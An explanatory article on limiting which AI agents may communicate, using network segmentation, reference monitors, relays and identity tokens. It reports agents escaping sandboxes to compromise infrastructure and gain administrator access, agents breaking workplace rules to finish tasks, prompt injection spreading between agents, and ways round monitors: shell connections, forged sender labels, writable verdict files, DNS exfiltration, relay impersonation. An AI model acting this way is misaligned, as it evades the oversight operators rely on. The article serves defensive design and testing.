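# Network segmentation and information-flow control for enforcing which AI agents may communicate

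## What does it mean to enforce a communication graph from outside the agents?

Network segmentation and information-flow control are two computer security methods for limiting how data moves between programs. Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks connections between them unless a rule permits them. Information-flow control labels data by how secret it is and how trustworthy its source is, then uses the labels to allow or refuse each transfer. Some organisations that run many AI agents together now want to use both methods to restrict which agents may exchange information, so that the agents themselves do not control the restrictions.

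An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another to complete it, perhaps searching email and then writing a file. Larger tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and passes the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent creates at run time to do a task.

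Two open protocols are in common use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools. In its *Specification* (2025), a server offers tools and data, the host is the application around the model, and a client is the connector inside the host. According to the release notes for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card with its skills, its address and the security scheme it requires. Another agent reads the card and sends a message or opens a task, which may run for a long time. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones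 and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that checks the stock through MCP and orders a missing ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A. The supplier's agent may offer a substitute.

Neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol (MCP) determines which agents may communicate. A2A is meant to help agents find each other, which is nearly the opposite aim. The MCP specification lists principles such as user consent before any tool runs, but says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves enforcement to whoever builds the application. The July 2026 version makes outside control easier. Each request now carries its method and tool name in an HTTP header, which comes before the request body, so a gateway between agent and server can refuse a call without parsing the body.

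### The graph and the reasons for restricting it

A communication graph shows the agents as points, with a directed link from one agent to another if the first may send messages to the second. A graph of *n* agents can have up to *n*(*n* − 1) links, so six agents could have up to 30.

For example, six agents might produce and publish software. Reader reads the web, and Records holds personal data. Both send messages to Planner, which sends to Coder, which sends to Reviewer, which sends to Publisher. The policy permits these five links and forbids the other 25 possible links. In the table, "link" means that the agent in the row may send messages directly to the agent in the column, and "chain" means that the row agent can reach the column agent only through a series of permitted links.

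| From \ To | Reader | Records | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | | none | link | chain | chain | chain |
| Records | none | | link | chain | chain | chain |
| Planner | none | none | | link | chain | chain |
| Coder | none | none | none | | link | chain |
| Reviewer | none | none | none | none | | link |
| Publisher | none | none | none | none | none | |

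Two agents form a reachable pair if a chain of one or more permitted links joins them. This graph has 14 reachable pairs, five joined by a direct link and nine only by a longer chain. So for 9 of the 25 forbidden links, information can still travel between the two agents through others. The other 16 pairs have no permitted route.

A drawback of the one-way links is that Coder cannot ask Planner what an instruction meant. The links are also incompatible with A2A in its ordinary form, in which a remote agent sends progress reports and questions back to the agent that assigned the task.

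One reason to accept this drawback is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. A web page might tell Reader to fetch customer addresses from Records and send them to Publisher. If all 30 links existed, Reader could try to do this. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections that pass from agent to agent as an old kind of attack, the hijacking of a program by untrusted input, which here spreads through messages whose sender label is only text. It puts self-propagating agent worms in the same class. Under the five-link graph, the hostile text has to survive Planner, Coder and Reviewer before it reaches Publisher. It may well survive, but Reader cannot query Records.

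Ordinary mistakes spread along the same links. A wrong claim that starts with Coder can reach two agents in this graph, compared with five in the full graph.

The remaining risk is that agents will act together without being asked to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, discusses the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026. OpenAI was running agents with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents were in separate sandboxes, which were supposed to ensure that the communication graph had no links. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents found a way to communicate across the sandboxes, compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

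### A rule in the prompt

The easiest way to impose the graph is to write it into the agents' instructions. For example, Reader's standing instructions could include "send messages only to Planner". Whether this is enough depends on how often models follow a written rule when it keeps them from finishing a task.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how often 12 open models broke rules in simulated workplaces. In each of 97 scenarios, an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a payment without a required second signature. On average, the models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the task and in 32.2% when it appeared in an internal document. Adding instructions to see the task through and automatic prompts to resume whenever the agent stopped raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%. Ignorance of the rule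 explains little of this, since in 98.3% of the document-rule violations with these additions, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such runs examined by a judging model, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting.

These rules covered payments, data and similar matters, not messages between agents. A rule in an agent's standing instructions probably resembles the user-stated case more than the document case, so the lower figures are the better guide. Models also differ widely, and some nearly always follow written rules. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7%.

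A boundary that holds only "nearly always" is a poor one, though. If each conflict carries an independent 4.7% chance of a breach, fifteen conflicts make at least one breach more likely than not. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something yields a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs the model receives, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails.

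A prompt can also lack the facts needed to apply a rule. In tests reported in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), models that had not been given the policy broke it in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Adding general rules to the prompt helped unevenly, and violations continued. The prompts in that experiment deliberately omitted details about particular people and files that would have shown when a rule applied, so part of the failure was missing information. A check outside the model can hold this information without showing it to the agent.

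### The reference monitor

The standard alternative is a reference monitor, a component outside the agents that checks every relevant request against a policy and that the agents can neither bypass nor alter. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study argued that existing defences kept outsiders out, but the unsolved threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could run their own programs.

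Anderson's monitor compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a table of permissions. Rows stand for whoever makes the request, columns for what they want to use. The communication graph is a small case of this table, with senders as rows, receivers as columns and five filled cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the programs under control can change it, its verdicts mean nothing.
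- It must run on every request. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody knows whether the other two requirements hold.

Anderson showed how a real system failed to meet these requirements. On the Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, the program called the operating system, which ran on the user's behalf with that confinement mostly suspended, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and testers had already broken into it several times.

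Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned similar ideas into general design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their "complete mediation" requires every access to be checked, and their "economy of mechanism" requires a small, simple design. They added "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. The policy for the six agents therefore only has to list the five permitted links, not the 25 forbidden ones.

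Li and colleagues apply Anderson's requirements to agents, and rules in the prompt fail all three. The model may not follow them, untrusted text in the same input can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

The check must sit outside the model, but it covers only the paths on which someone has placed it. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. The built-in web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host the agent wanted to contact, but under all three products a shell command reached an internal host unchecked. When the model chose its own actions, it made that connection in five of five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code, where it never tried. A rule on Coder's messaging tool therefore can't enforce the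 communication graph if Coder also has a shell that can open a network connection.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that tries to meet the three requirements for tool calls. ARM runs as a separate process, as the only proxy between the model and its MCP tools, and checks each call against four layers of fixed rules, any of which can block it. ARM sees every call only if the deployment gives the model no other route to the tools, which ARM's code can't ensure by itself. *Agenra* (2026) goes further on verification. The part that authorises calls is written in Lean, a language that supports machine-checked proofs, and its developers proved properties of the functions that actually run. Users must still trust the Python code that carries calls to that core, the judgments of human reviewers and the behaviour of external tools.

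The monitor also has to identify the sender of each message. Anderson assumed reliable identification of users and protected communication lines, but a system of agents doesn't automatically provide either. In tests by Li and colleagues, a subagent wrote a false sender label into its own report. Claude Code and Gemini CLI formatted the report so that the false label could be distinguished from a real one, but Codex CLI did not. If Reader can label a message as coming from Planner, the monitor will pass it to Coder even if its list of allowed links is correct. The monitor therefore has to get the sender's identity from the infrastructure, not from the message text.

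### Why the model stays outside the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. For the six agents, it includes the operating systems and sandboxes, whatever carries the messages, the system that establishes identities, the list of five links, and the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the language model should never be part of the trusted computing base, regardless of why it misbehaves.

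Suppose Coder tries to contact Records. It may have read an injected instruction, misunderstood its task, or acquired an unintended aim in training. The request has the same sender and receiver in each case, so a monitor that checks only those two against the list will refuse it without anyone first having to work out why Coder made it.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states this kind of guarantee as a theorem. Its monitor is a fixed function that allows an event if the policy admits it, given the events so far, and denies it otherwise. For a bare communication graph, where *E* is the set of permitted links, the monitor delivers a message from *a* to *b* exactly when (*a*, *b*) is in *E*. No delivered message can then cross a forbidden link, whatever sequence of messages the agents attempt. The proof is almost trivial in this case and assumes nothing about the model's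 behaviour, but it does assume that every message passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly identifies each message's sender, content and recipient. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in satisfying those two assumptions.

A second language model can act as the monitor and judge requests that no simple list anticipates, but this puts a model back into the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor which is right 99% of the time leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit. Li and colleagues found that the model-based monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI blocked the action whenever the model's reply was broken, across all ten combinations of product and type of fault tested. But both monitors read text that the agent being judged had written, and Codex CLI stored its verdict in a file that the agent could change. The researchers did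 not try to persuade either monitor to approve a harmful action, so how easily that could happen is unknown.

Training still matters when the model is treated as untrusted, because a well-behaved Coder sends fewer forbidden requests and puts less strain on the monitor. A system can also enforce the five links correctly even if someone chose the wrong ones, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open how to choose the right ones. Researchers dispute how long outside enforcement will keep working against more capable agents.

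Even a monitor that checks every link perfectly leaves the nine longer chains in place. Segmentation can remove the direct connection from Records to Publisher, but a customer's address can still reach Publisher through a series of permitted messages, starting with one from Records to Planner. Information-flow control is meant to prevent this. The address would carry a label marking it as personal, the label would stay with it at each step, and a check on the link from Reviewer to Publisher would block it.

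## How does network segmentation enforce the graph?

Older company networks keep their defences at the edge, where a firewall separates the internal network from the internet. A machine inside can usually connect to any other machine inside. The main objection, given in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) from the US standards institute NIST, is that once an attacker breaches the perimeter, nothing hinders movement from one machine to the next. If the six agents ran on such a network, all 30 links between them would be open, whatever the organisation's diagram showed.

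### From the perimeter to the single workload

In a zero trust design, the system authenticates and authorises each request instead of trusting it because of its network location. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, was arguing against location-based trust in 2004, before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move freely around the boarding area because everyone there counts as screened. The checkpoint can't apply further policy to people who have already passed it, so more specific control requires a smaller area behind it. Microsegmentation divides the network into very small zones, often one per workload (a running program and its container or virtual machine), and denies traffic between zones unless a rule permits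 it. Each of the six agents would have its own zone.

Zero-trust designs split the checkpoint into a policy enforcement point and a policy decision point. The enforcement point sits on the path between the requester and the resource, where it opens, monitors and closes connections. The decision point contains a policy engine, which decides which connections to allow, and a policy administrator, which configures the enforcement points to match. Several enforcement points can therefore share one list of permitted links. Commands travel over a control plane, separate from the network that carries the data. The enforcement and decision points both belong to the trusted computing base, and anyone who can write to the control plane can change which links the graph permits.

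The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the same exchange for government departments in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025). The enforcement point forwards each request with the information it has about the requester, and the decision point may also check device health, logs or threat reports before it responds. A user on a known office laptop in working hours might get more access than the same user at night on an unknown device abroad. Much of this context is useless for agents, which can run at any hour. It is probably better to check an agent's current task and software version.

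CISA recommends moving to segmentation one application or workflow at a time. An organisation picks a candidate, lists its dependencies, chooses a policy and deploys it, perhaps first in a permissive mode that flags violations without blocking them. This mode finds forgotten dependencies in conventional software, which tends to make the same connections every week. It's less reliable for agents, because an agent chooses its actions as it goes and may need new connections for its next task even after two weeks without violations.

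That guide mostly covers concepts and planning. CISA promised a technical sequel with implementation scenarios, but there was no sign of one by early December 2026. In June 2026 CISA published another guide in the series, on replacing central internet gateways with a mostly cloud-based bundle of networking and security services. *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions only one earlier guide on microsegmentation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published its own technical roadmap, *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026).

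Adoption is slow even where the government requires it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the zero-trust plans of 22 US civilian agencies. According to GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), five had fully addressed the selected guidance by August 2026. Limited staff and money were among the reasons the other 17 had not. Several departments, including Energy and Education, had not fully identified the actors in their own systems. An organisation that had not fully identified its agents could not draw the communication graph.

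### Six agents, five permissions

Suppose the six agents run on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers across a group of machines (a cluster). Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. Each agent needs its own pod because the network rules apply at the pod's boundary. If Planner and Coder shared a pod, the rules wouldn't control messages between them.

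Each agent also needs its own cryptographic identity. Six government cybersecurity agencies recommend this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), along with a trusted registry that ties every identity to an approved role. The system refuses any agent or key not in the registry, and operators regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. In practice, an issuing service gives each pod a certificate, a signed statement that whoever holds a particular private key is, say, Coder. Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful.

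The next step is to deny all connections by default. Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other pod until someone adds a policy, so the first rule has to close all 30 links, including the five the agents need. It should block both incoming and outgoing connections.

The operator can now open the links one at a time. Each link needs two permissions, one for the sender to connect out and one for the receiver to accept, so the five links need ten. Requiring both protects against mistakes, because if someone wrongly permits Records to connect out to Publisher, the link stays closed unless Publisher is also wrongly permitted to accept. The rules below set the default and open the link from Planner to Coder. They come from three Kubernetes network policies, without the headers that give each policy its name and version.

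```yaml
# 1. Every agent: no connections in or out
podSelector: {}
policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
---
# 2. Planner may open connections to Coder
podSelector: {matchLabels: {agent: planner}}
policyTypes: [Egress]
egress:
- to:
  - podSelector: {matchLabels: {agent: coder}}
  ports:
  - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
---
# 3. Coder accepts connections from Planner
podSelector: {matchLabels: {agent: coder}}
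policyTypes: [Ingress]
ingress:
- from:
  - podSelector: {matchLabels: {agent: planner}}
  ports:
  - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
```

"Ingress" means incoming and "egress" outgoing. The empty selector in the first rule matches every pod in the agents' part of the cluster. Kubernetes network policies can only add permissions to a default denial, so their order doesn't matter, and a link stays closed unless a rule allows it. Kubernetes relies on a network plug-in to enforce the policies. If the installed plug-in doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts the rules, but every link stays open. An operator can easily check enforcement by attempting all 30 connections and confirming that 25 fail.

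These rules identify Planner by a tag on its pod, which the plug-in translates into a network address. Mutual authentication gives stronger evidence of identity, usually through mutual TLS. Each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key before any message passes, and the two encrypt what they send. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends this for all calls between agents and from agents to services. Coder can then identify the caller from the connection itself, so the false sender labels that a subagent wrote in the tests by Li and colleagues would not work. Mutual TLS identifies the workload that sent a message, but not where the words came from. If Planner passes on a paragraph that Reader copied from a hostile web page, the paragraph still arrives at Coder with Planner's valid certificate.

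All six agents also have to reach a language model outside the group, often on a provider's servers, and Publisher has to reach the site where it publishes. The policy should name these destinations and block the rest. Standard Kubernetes rules accept only numeric addresses for outside services, and large services change theirs often, so operators usually add a plug-in that filters by name. When an agent looks up a permitted name, the plug-in reads the addresses returned and allows traffic to them.

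Reader doesn't fit this pattern because it reads the open web, and nobody can list every page in advance. A proxy can limit it to fetching pages and log its requests, but a page request can still carry data out in the page's address. It is safest to assume that anything Reader receives can leave the organisation. This is tolerable as long as Reader never receives anything confidential, so nothing should flow back to it from Planner.

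### What each enforcement point can see

An enforcement point can apply only rules about things it observes. The table shows what four common kinds of enforcement point could do with the link from Planner to Coder.

| Enforcement point | What it sees | A rule it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Addresses, ports and protocol | Planner's pod may connect to Coder's on port 8443 | What the message contains |
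| Service mesh | Certified identity, request method and path | Planner may submit a task to Coder but may not open Coder's settings page | What the task asks for |
| Agent or tool gateway | Message type, tool name and arguments | Planner may start a task with Coder, for one named code repository only | Traffic that takes another route |
| Sandbox or virtual machine boundary | Everything that leaves the sandbox | Planner's machine may reach the gateway and nothing else | The inside of encrypted traffic |

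A service mesh is a set of small proxies, commonly one beside each workload, that handle certificates and encryption for the workloads. Because a mesh proxy decrypts the request, it can distinguish a new task from a request for Coder's settings, which a packet filter can't do if both use port 8443.

Gateways go further by interpreting the agent protocols. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, shows why a list of permitted tools is too crude. A tool that sets how many copies of a service run is harmless in most calls, but it shuts the service down when its argument is zero. MCP's new request header gives the gateway the tool's name, but the gateway must still read the request body to enforce a rule about an argument.

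None of the four can evaluate free text. A gateway can check that Planner sent Coder a task of the right type, under the size limit and for an approved repository, but it can't determine whether the instruction inside is sensible or came from an attacker unless someone adds a model to read it.

The sandbox boundary is the crudest of the four, but it is the hardest to bypass because a rule there applies to the shell, the tools and any program the agent writes. A gateway would have missed the unchecked shell connections in the tests by Li and colleagues, since the shell would never have called it.

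Encryption limits what can be inspected at a network boundary. The boundary can decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, but Mascellino reports that CISA's June 2026 guidance no longer recommends this in all cases because of the complexity and delay. Agents that must send everything to a gateway avoid the problem, because the gateway is the intended recipient and holds the keys.

Where the enforcement software runs also matters. CISA notes that network devices such as routers are familiar and work with old equipment, but may provide little information about identities and workflows. Endpoint software provides more, but must be installed and maintained on every endpoint. When used to control agents, it also shares a machine with the program it is supposed to restrain. A mesh proxy in Planner's own pod can't reliably control what Planner sends if code running there can bypass it. The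 proxy on Coder's side still checks what arrives, and a packet filter outside both pods can block traffic that bypasses Planner's proxy. CISA advises organisations to ask how an adversary could bypass each kind of segmentation before choosing one.

So these mechanisms work best together. The packet filter or sandbox limits an agent to one outbound route, and the gateway on that route applies finer-grained rules.

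### A seven-layer design for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha published a detailed design of this kind in October 2026. It is for agents that operate a Kubernetes cluster, reading logs and restarting services. It assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every tool call the agent makes afterwards. Its seven layers are identity, permissions inside the cluster, sandboxes for generated code, network rules, a gateway, protection of data and secrets, and detection of attacks in progress. Human approvals and spending limits apply to all of them.

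The network layer blocks all traffic by default, then allows an agent's pod to reach only DNS, the gateway and one model provider. The pod has no route to the Kubernetes API server, which handles every change to the cluster. To restart a service, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks the agent, the user, the tool and its arguments. A separate tool server then makes the change with credentials that the agent never sees. The API server also applies its own rules to the request, so a stolen credential does not get an agent past every check.

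In one of the paper's worked examples, an attacker who controls a program in the cluster writes into its log an instruction to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. A quarantined agent with read-only tools reads the log and passes a summary to a planning agent as quoted data. If the planning agent follows the instruction anyway, the gateway rejects its request. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the API server rejects it. The paper counts three independent enforcement points here. Two is a fairer count, because the quoting helps only if the planner's model treats quoted text as data, and the paper's own first principle is that the model is not a security boundary.

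The paper's sample network policy allows every pod tagged as an agent to reach the same three destinations. It blocks direct connections between agents but does not distinguish Reader from Publisher, so the gateway has to enforce any difference between them. The gateway software the paper suggests can authorise A2A messages, but the sample gateway policy covers only tool calls, so an operator with six agents would have to add rules for the five links. The paper's matrix of threats and controls lists the gateway as the only primary defence against one agent impersonating another, and the network rules as support.

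A smaller gap in the sample network policy is that it lets agents look up any domain name. An agent can put data in an invented name, and the lookup can carry that data to whoever runs the server that answers for that domain. The policy could allow lookups only for permitted destinations.

The paper does not measure attack success rates, delay or cost, but it proposes experiments that would. It also maps the design to the main cloud services. Amazon's own network plug-in cannot filter outgoing traffic by domain name, while Azure and Google offer this with limits. Microsoft warns that performance may drop above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod, and Google allows at most 50 addresses for each name. Amazon also had no managed sandbox for untrusted code, so its customers had to install and patch one themselves.

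Podala Narasimha lists several remaining risks. The agent must reach its model provider, so the provider receives whatever is in the agent's context. Each new gateway and policy engine adds to the trusted computing base. Somebody also has to check that the many policies in different tools remain consistent.

### Agyn's overlay network

Agyn is an open-source platform for running agents, also on Kubernetes, that prioritizes identity over network addresses. An agent's pod starts when a message arrives for the agent, and the platform creates a new certificate for that agent during start-up (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026, *Agyn*). All the pod's traffic to the platform's services runs over an overlay. The overlay is a virtual network on top of the ordinary one and uses mutual TLS throughout. An agent without permission for a service cannot connect to it, and the platform identifies the caller before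 any application code runs. Rose and colleagues list overlays as one of three main ways to build a zero-trust network, alongside microsegmentation and rules based primarily on identity.

By default, the platform stops the pod and deletes its network identity after five idle minutes, so a stolen certificate would not stay useful for long. But the agent's files survive, and the next message starts a new pod with those files attached. An injected instruction that the agent had saved in its workspace would then return under a new, valid identity.

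Agents on Agyn collaborate through threads, which are conversations that the platform stores. Only named participants may take part in a thread, and a separate permission system above the network checks this. For the six-agent graph, the overlay would block each pod from reaching services it doesn't need, while the link from Planner to Coder would be Planner's permission to hold a conversation with Coder. Neither published design, then, relies on the packet filter alone to enforce the communication graph.

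Separation is weaker inside a pod. Agyn runs each MCP tool server in its own container, with its own files, and gives secrets only to the container that needs them. The containers still share a local network interface, so traffic between the agent and its tools never reaches the overlay. They also appear to share one connection to the overlay. If so, a compromised tool server could probably send messages under the agent's identity.

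Benkovich and Valkov, who developed Agyn, dismiss the cluster's service mesh as too coarse for agents. But Podala Narasimha accepts either a mesh or separately issued certificates for the same job, and a mesh can give each workload its own identity, so the gap between a mesh and Agyn's approach is probably narrower than they suggest. Their evaluation can't settle the question because it includes no attack tests, only the vendor's own feature table, in which Agyn is the only one of five platforms with all seven features. Their paper also lists finer control over which identities may connect to what as future work.

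### Connections carry data both ways

All of these rules decide who may open a connection, whereas the communication graph says which way information may travel.

When Planner opens a connection to Coder and sends a task, Coder replies over the same connection. The filter records the connection as allowed and lets the return traffic through. It has to, because TCP, the protocol that carries almost all of these messages, cannot set up a connection unless packets travel in both directions. An ordinary web reply can contain any amount of text, so the rule "Planner may connect to Coder" also lets Coder send text to Planner, although the graph has no such link. Most of the information can even flow against the direction of the connection, as when Coder connects to Planner to collect its next task and the instructions travel from Planner to Coder.

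If every link among the six agents also carries free-text replies, all 30 pairs are reachable, not just 14. For example, without violating the network policy, Records can send a customer's address to Planner, Planner can include it in its next reply to Reader, and Reader can send it anywhere on the web.

A one-way device, often called a data diode, physically removes the return path. It usually consists of an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. TCP can't work across it, so software on each side has to imitate the other end of the connection. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it repeats messages or adds redundant data that the receiving side can use to repair losses. A diode is practical between two rooms of equipment, for example to bring web pages in to a group of agents that must leak nothing. It is little help for agents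 that share a server or run in someone else's cloud.

Most organisations would instead pass all messages through a relay, which is ordinary software with no model in it. Planner connects to the relay and leaves a message for Coder. The relay takes the sender's identity from the certificate, checks that the pair (Planner, Coder) is on its list, stores the message and returns a fixed receipt. Coder later connects and collects the message. The network rules only have to allow every agent to connect to the relay and block connections between agents. The five links now exist only in the relay's list, so the relay has to meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor.

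The receipt Planner gets from the relay must not depend on anything Coder does. If the receipt showed that Coder's queue was full, Coder could signal to Planner by choosing when to empty it. A gateway that forwards Coder's answer to Planner also lets Coder send information back, however strictly the gateway checks the request.

With strict one-way links, Reviewer cannot send faulty code back to Coder with an explanation, so a rejected change waits until a person looks at it. The organisation can fix this by adding a Reviewer-to-Coder link to the relay's list. That raises the number of reachable pairs from 14 to 15, whereas allowing free-text replies on every link would raise it to 30.

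## Does segmentation hold when one of the agents is compromised?

In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested the relay in Connexin with one agent under an attacker's control. They had built Connexin for clinical research, where one agent might define a group of patients and another might review the result. It has a worker agent and a reviewer agent, each in its own container on its own network, and a gateway that takes in work from outside. Only the relay connects to all three networks. It checks the sender, receiver and type of each message, holds permitted messages in mailboxes and records its decisions in an audit ledger. Connexin had already passed its own test suite, which checked that it worked as designed.

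The study assumes that an attacker fully controls the worker's code, for example after a prompt injection. A script acting as the attacker ran twelve attacks 100 times each. Five attacks tried to bypass the relay by connecting directly to the reviewer or the gateway, or to break its routing rules by using a forbidden route, a forbidden message type or a nonexistent recipient. All 500 attempts failed. Six other attacks succeeded in all 600 attempts. The table lists these six and the repairs that followed.

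| What the worker did | Successes on the original relay | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sent messages in the reviewer's name | 100 of 100 | Each agent gets a secret token, and the relay refuses a message if the token doesn't match the named sender |
| Sent a captured request again | 100 of 100 | Each request carries a one-time number and a timestamp, and the relay refuses repeats and anything outside a 30-second window |
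| Read the gateway's mailbox | 100 of 100 | Only a mailbox's owner can read it |
| Marked the gateway's messages as handled, so that the gateway never received them | 100 of 100 | The same owner-only rule covers acknowledgements |
| Read the audit ledger | 100 of 100 | Only the operator's credential opens the ledger |
| Connected to the internet | 100 of 100 | The agents' networks have no route to the internet |

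The twelfth attack, sending a message without a credential, did not apply to the original relay because it issued none.

The original relay accepted whatever sender name a message contained, so its ledger recorded all 100 forged messages as coming from the reviewer. The worker's 100 false acknowledgements looked like ordinary ones in the ledger, and its reads of the gateway's mailbox left no entry. Anyone investigating an incident from this ledger would have blamed the reviewer, and perhaps changed its model or prompt, while the compromised worker kept running.

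Suppose the six agents used a relay like this and an attacker took over Reader. Reader could impersonate Planner, Coder and Reviewer, which would give it four links instead of the one it is permitted. It could also open Planner's mailbox, read the customer addresses that Records had left there, and send them out over the web. Enforcing a communication graph therefore requires verifying the identities of receivers as well as senders.

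The repairs took about 80 lines of Python. When Alzahrani and Alaskar repeated the attacks, all 1,200 attempts failed, including the 100 without a credential. For refused requests, the ledger now showed the worker's real identity beside the one it had claimed. The repairs slowed the relay only slightly. Handing it a 1 KB message took a median of 0.53 ms longer than sending the message directly, compared with 0.29 ms longer before the repairs, and throughput with 16 simultaneous senders fell by 8%. Polling added far more delay because the agents checked their mailboxes only every half second. The median message took about 265 ms to arrive, compared with 2 ms by the direct route.

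The evidence is weaker than the 600 successful attacks suggest, because they came from repeating fixed scripts 100 times each. The repetition mostly rules out accidents of timing, so the results demonstrate only six weaknesses. The repaired relay faced only the attacks it had been designed to stop. Connexin had two agents on one host and no language model, so the study shows what a compromised agent could do but not how a model would behave. It did not test attempts to escape from a container or attack the relay itself. The tokens would not protect against an attacker who could read the relay's traffic, which would require mutual TLS or signed messages. Cutting off the internet is also easier in this test than in practice, because real agents usually need to reach a language model.

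### Where an agent's identity comes from

In Connexin, the operator gives each agent its token. A larger system needs an automatic way to decide which program gets which credential. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how SPIRE, open-source software for identifying workloads, does this in two steps. A central server first verifies the host machine. A helper program on that machine then queries the operating system or Kubernetes to find out which workload is requesting an identity, and issues a matching credential. The workload needs no password beforehand. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent can now also exchange this credential directly for other secrets it needs from Vault, a widely used secret store.

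SPIRE establishes the caller's identity, but another component has to specify which links are permitted. SPIRE also identifies workloads by their attributes on the platform, so if Planner and Coder ran in one process, they would probably share an identity.

*AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, argues that certificates of this kind take too long to issue for short-lived agents, and that an identity used for an MCP tool call has no counterpart in A2A. The first objection seems too broad, since Agyn already issues a certificate each time an agent's pod starts, but it may hold for subagents that last only a few seconds. The second is harder to dismiss, because although drafts for common standards appeared in early 2026, the authorisation section of one read only "TODO Security".

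### SAGA's contact tokens

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) combines identity with permission to make contact. People register with a central service, the Provider, which verifies that they are human. They then register their agents. For each agent, the owner writes a contact policy listing who may contact it and how many one-time keys each contact may use, and uploads a supply of these keys.

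To contact Coder, Planner sends a request to the Provider. The Provider checks Coder's policy, deducts one key from Planner's allowance and returns Coder's address with a one-time public key. The two agents then connect using mutual TLS and compute a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In the textbook form of the exchange, Coder has a one-time secret *k* and public key *g*<sup>*k*</sup>, and Planner has a long-term secret *p* and public key *g*<sup>*p*</sup>, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Planner computes (*g*<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*p*</sup> and Coder computes (*g*<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>. These are the same value, which nobody else can feasibly compute from the public keys.

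Coder uses this secret to encrypt a token containing an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and Planner's public key. Planner attaches the token to each request. If another agent steals the token and presents it under its own identity, Coder detects that the keys don't match and closes the connection.

The agents contact the Provider again only when a token runs out. If *R* is the round-trip time to the Provider, *t* the time for the cryptography and *Q* the number of requests per token, then *m* requests add a delay of

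*c*(*m*) = (*R* + *t*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉.

An agent making 100 requests must contact the Provider ten times if *Q* is 10, and twice if *Q* is 50. A larger *Q* saves time but lets a hijacked agent make more requests before anyone checks its permission again. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three test tasks, less than 0.6% of the total time, with *Q* set to 10, the agents in Asia and Europe, and the Provider on the US west coast.

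Syros and colleagues ran eight attacks against SAGA, which stopped seven, including attempts to use expired or stolen tokens and to register copies of an agent. In the eighth, a malicious agent already had a valid token and could keep using it until it ran out. An attacker who took over Planner could also contact every agent whose policy admits Planner, until somebody noticed and changed those policies.

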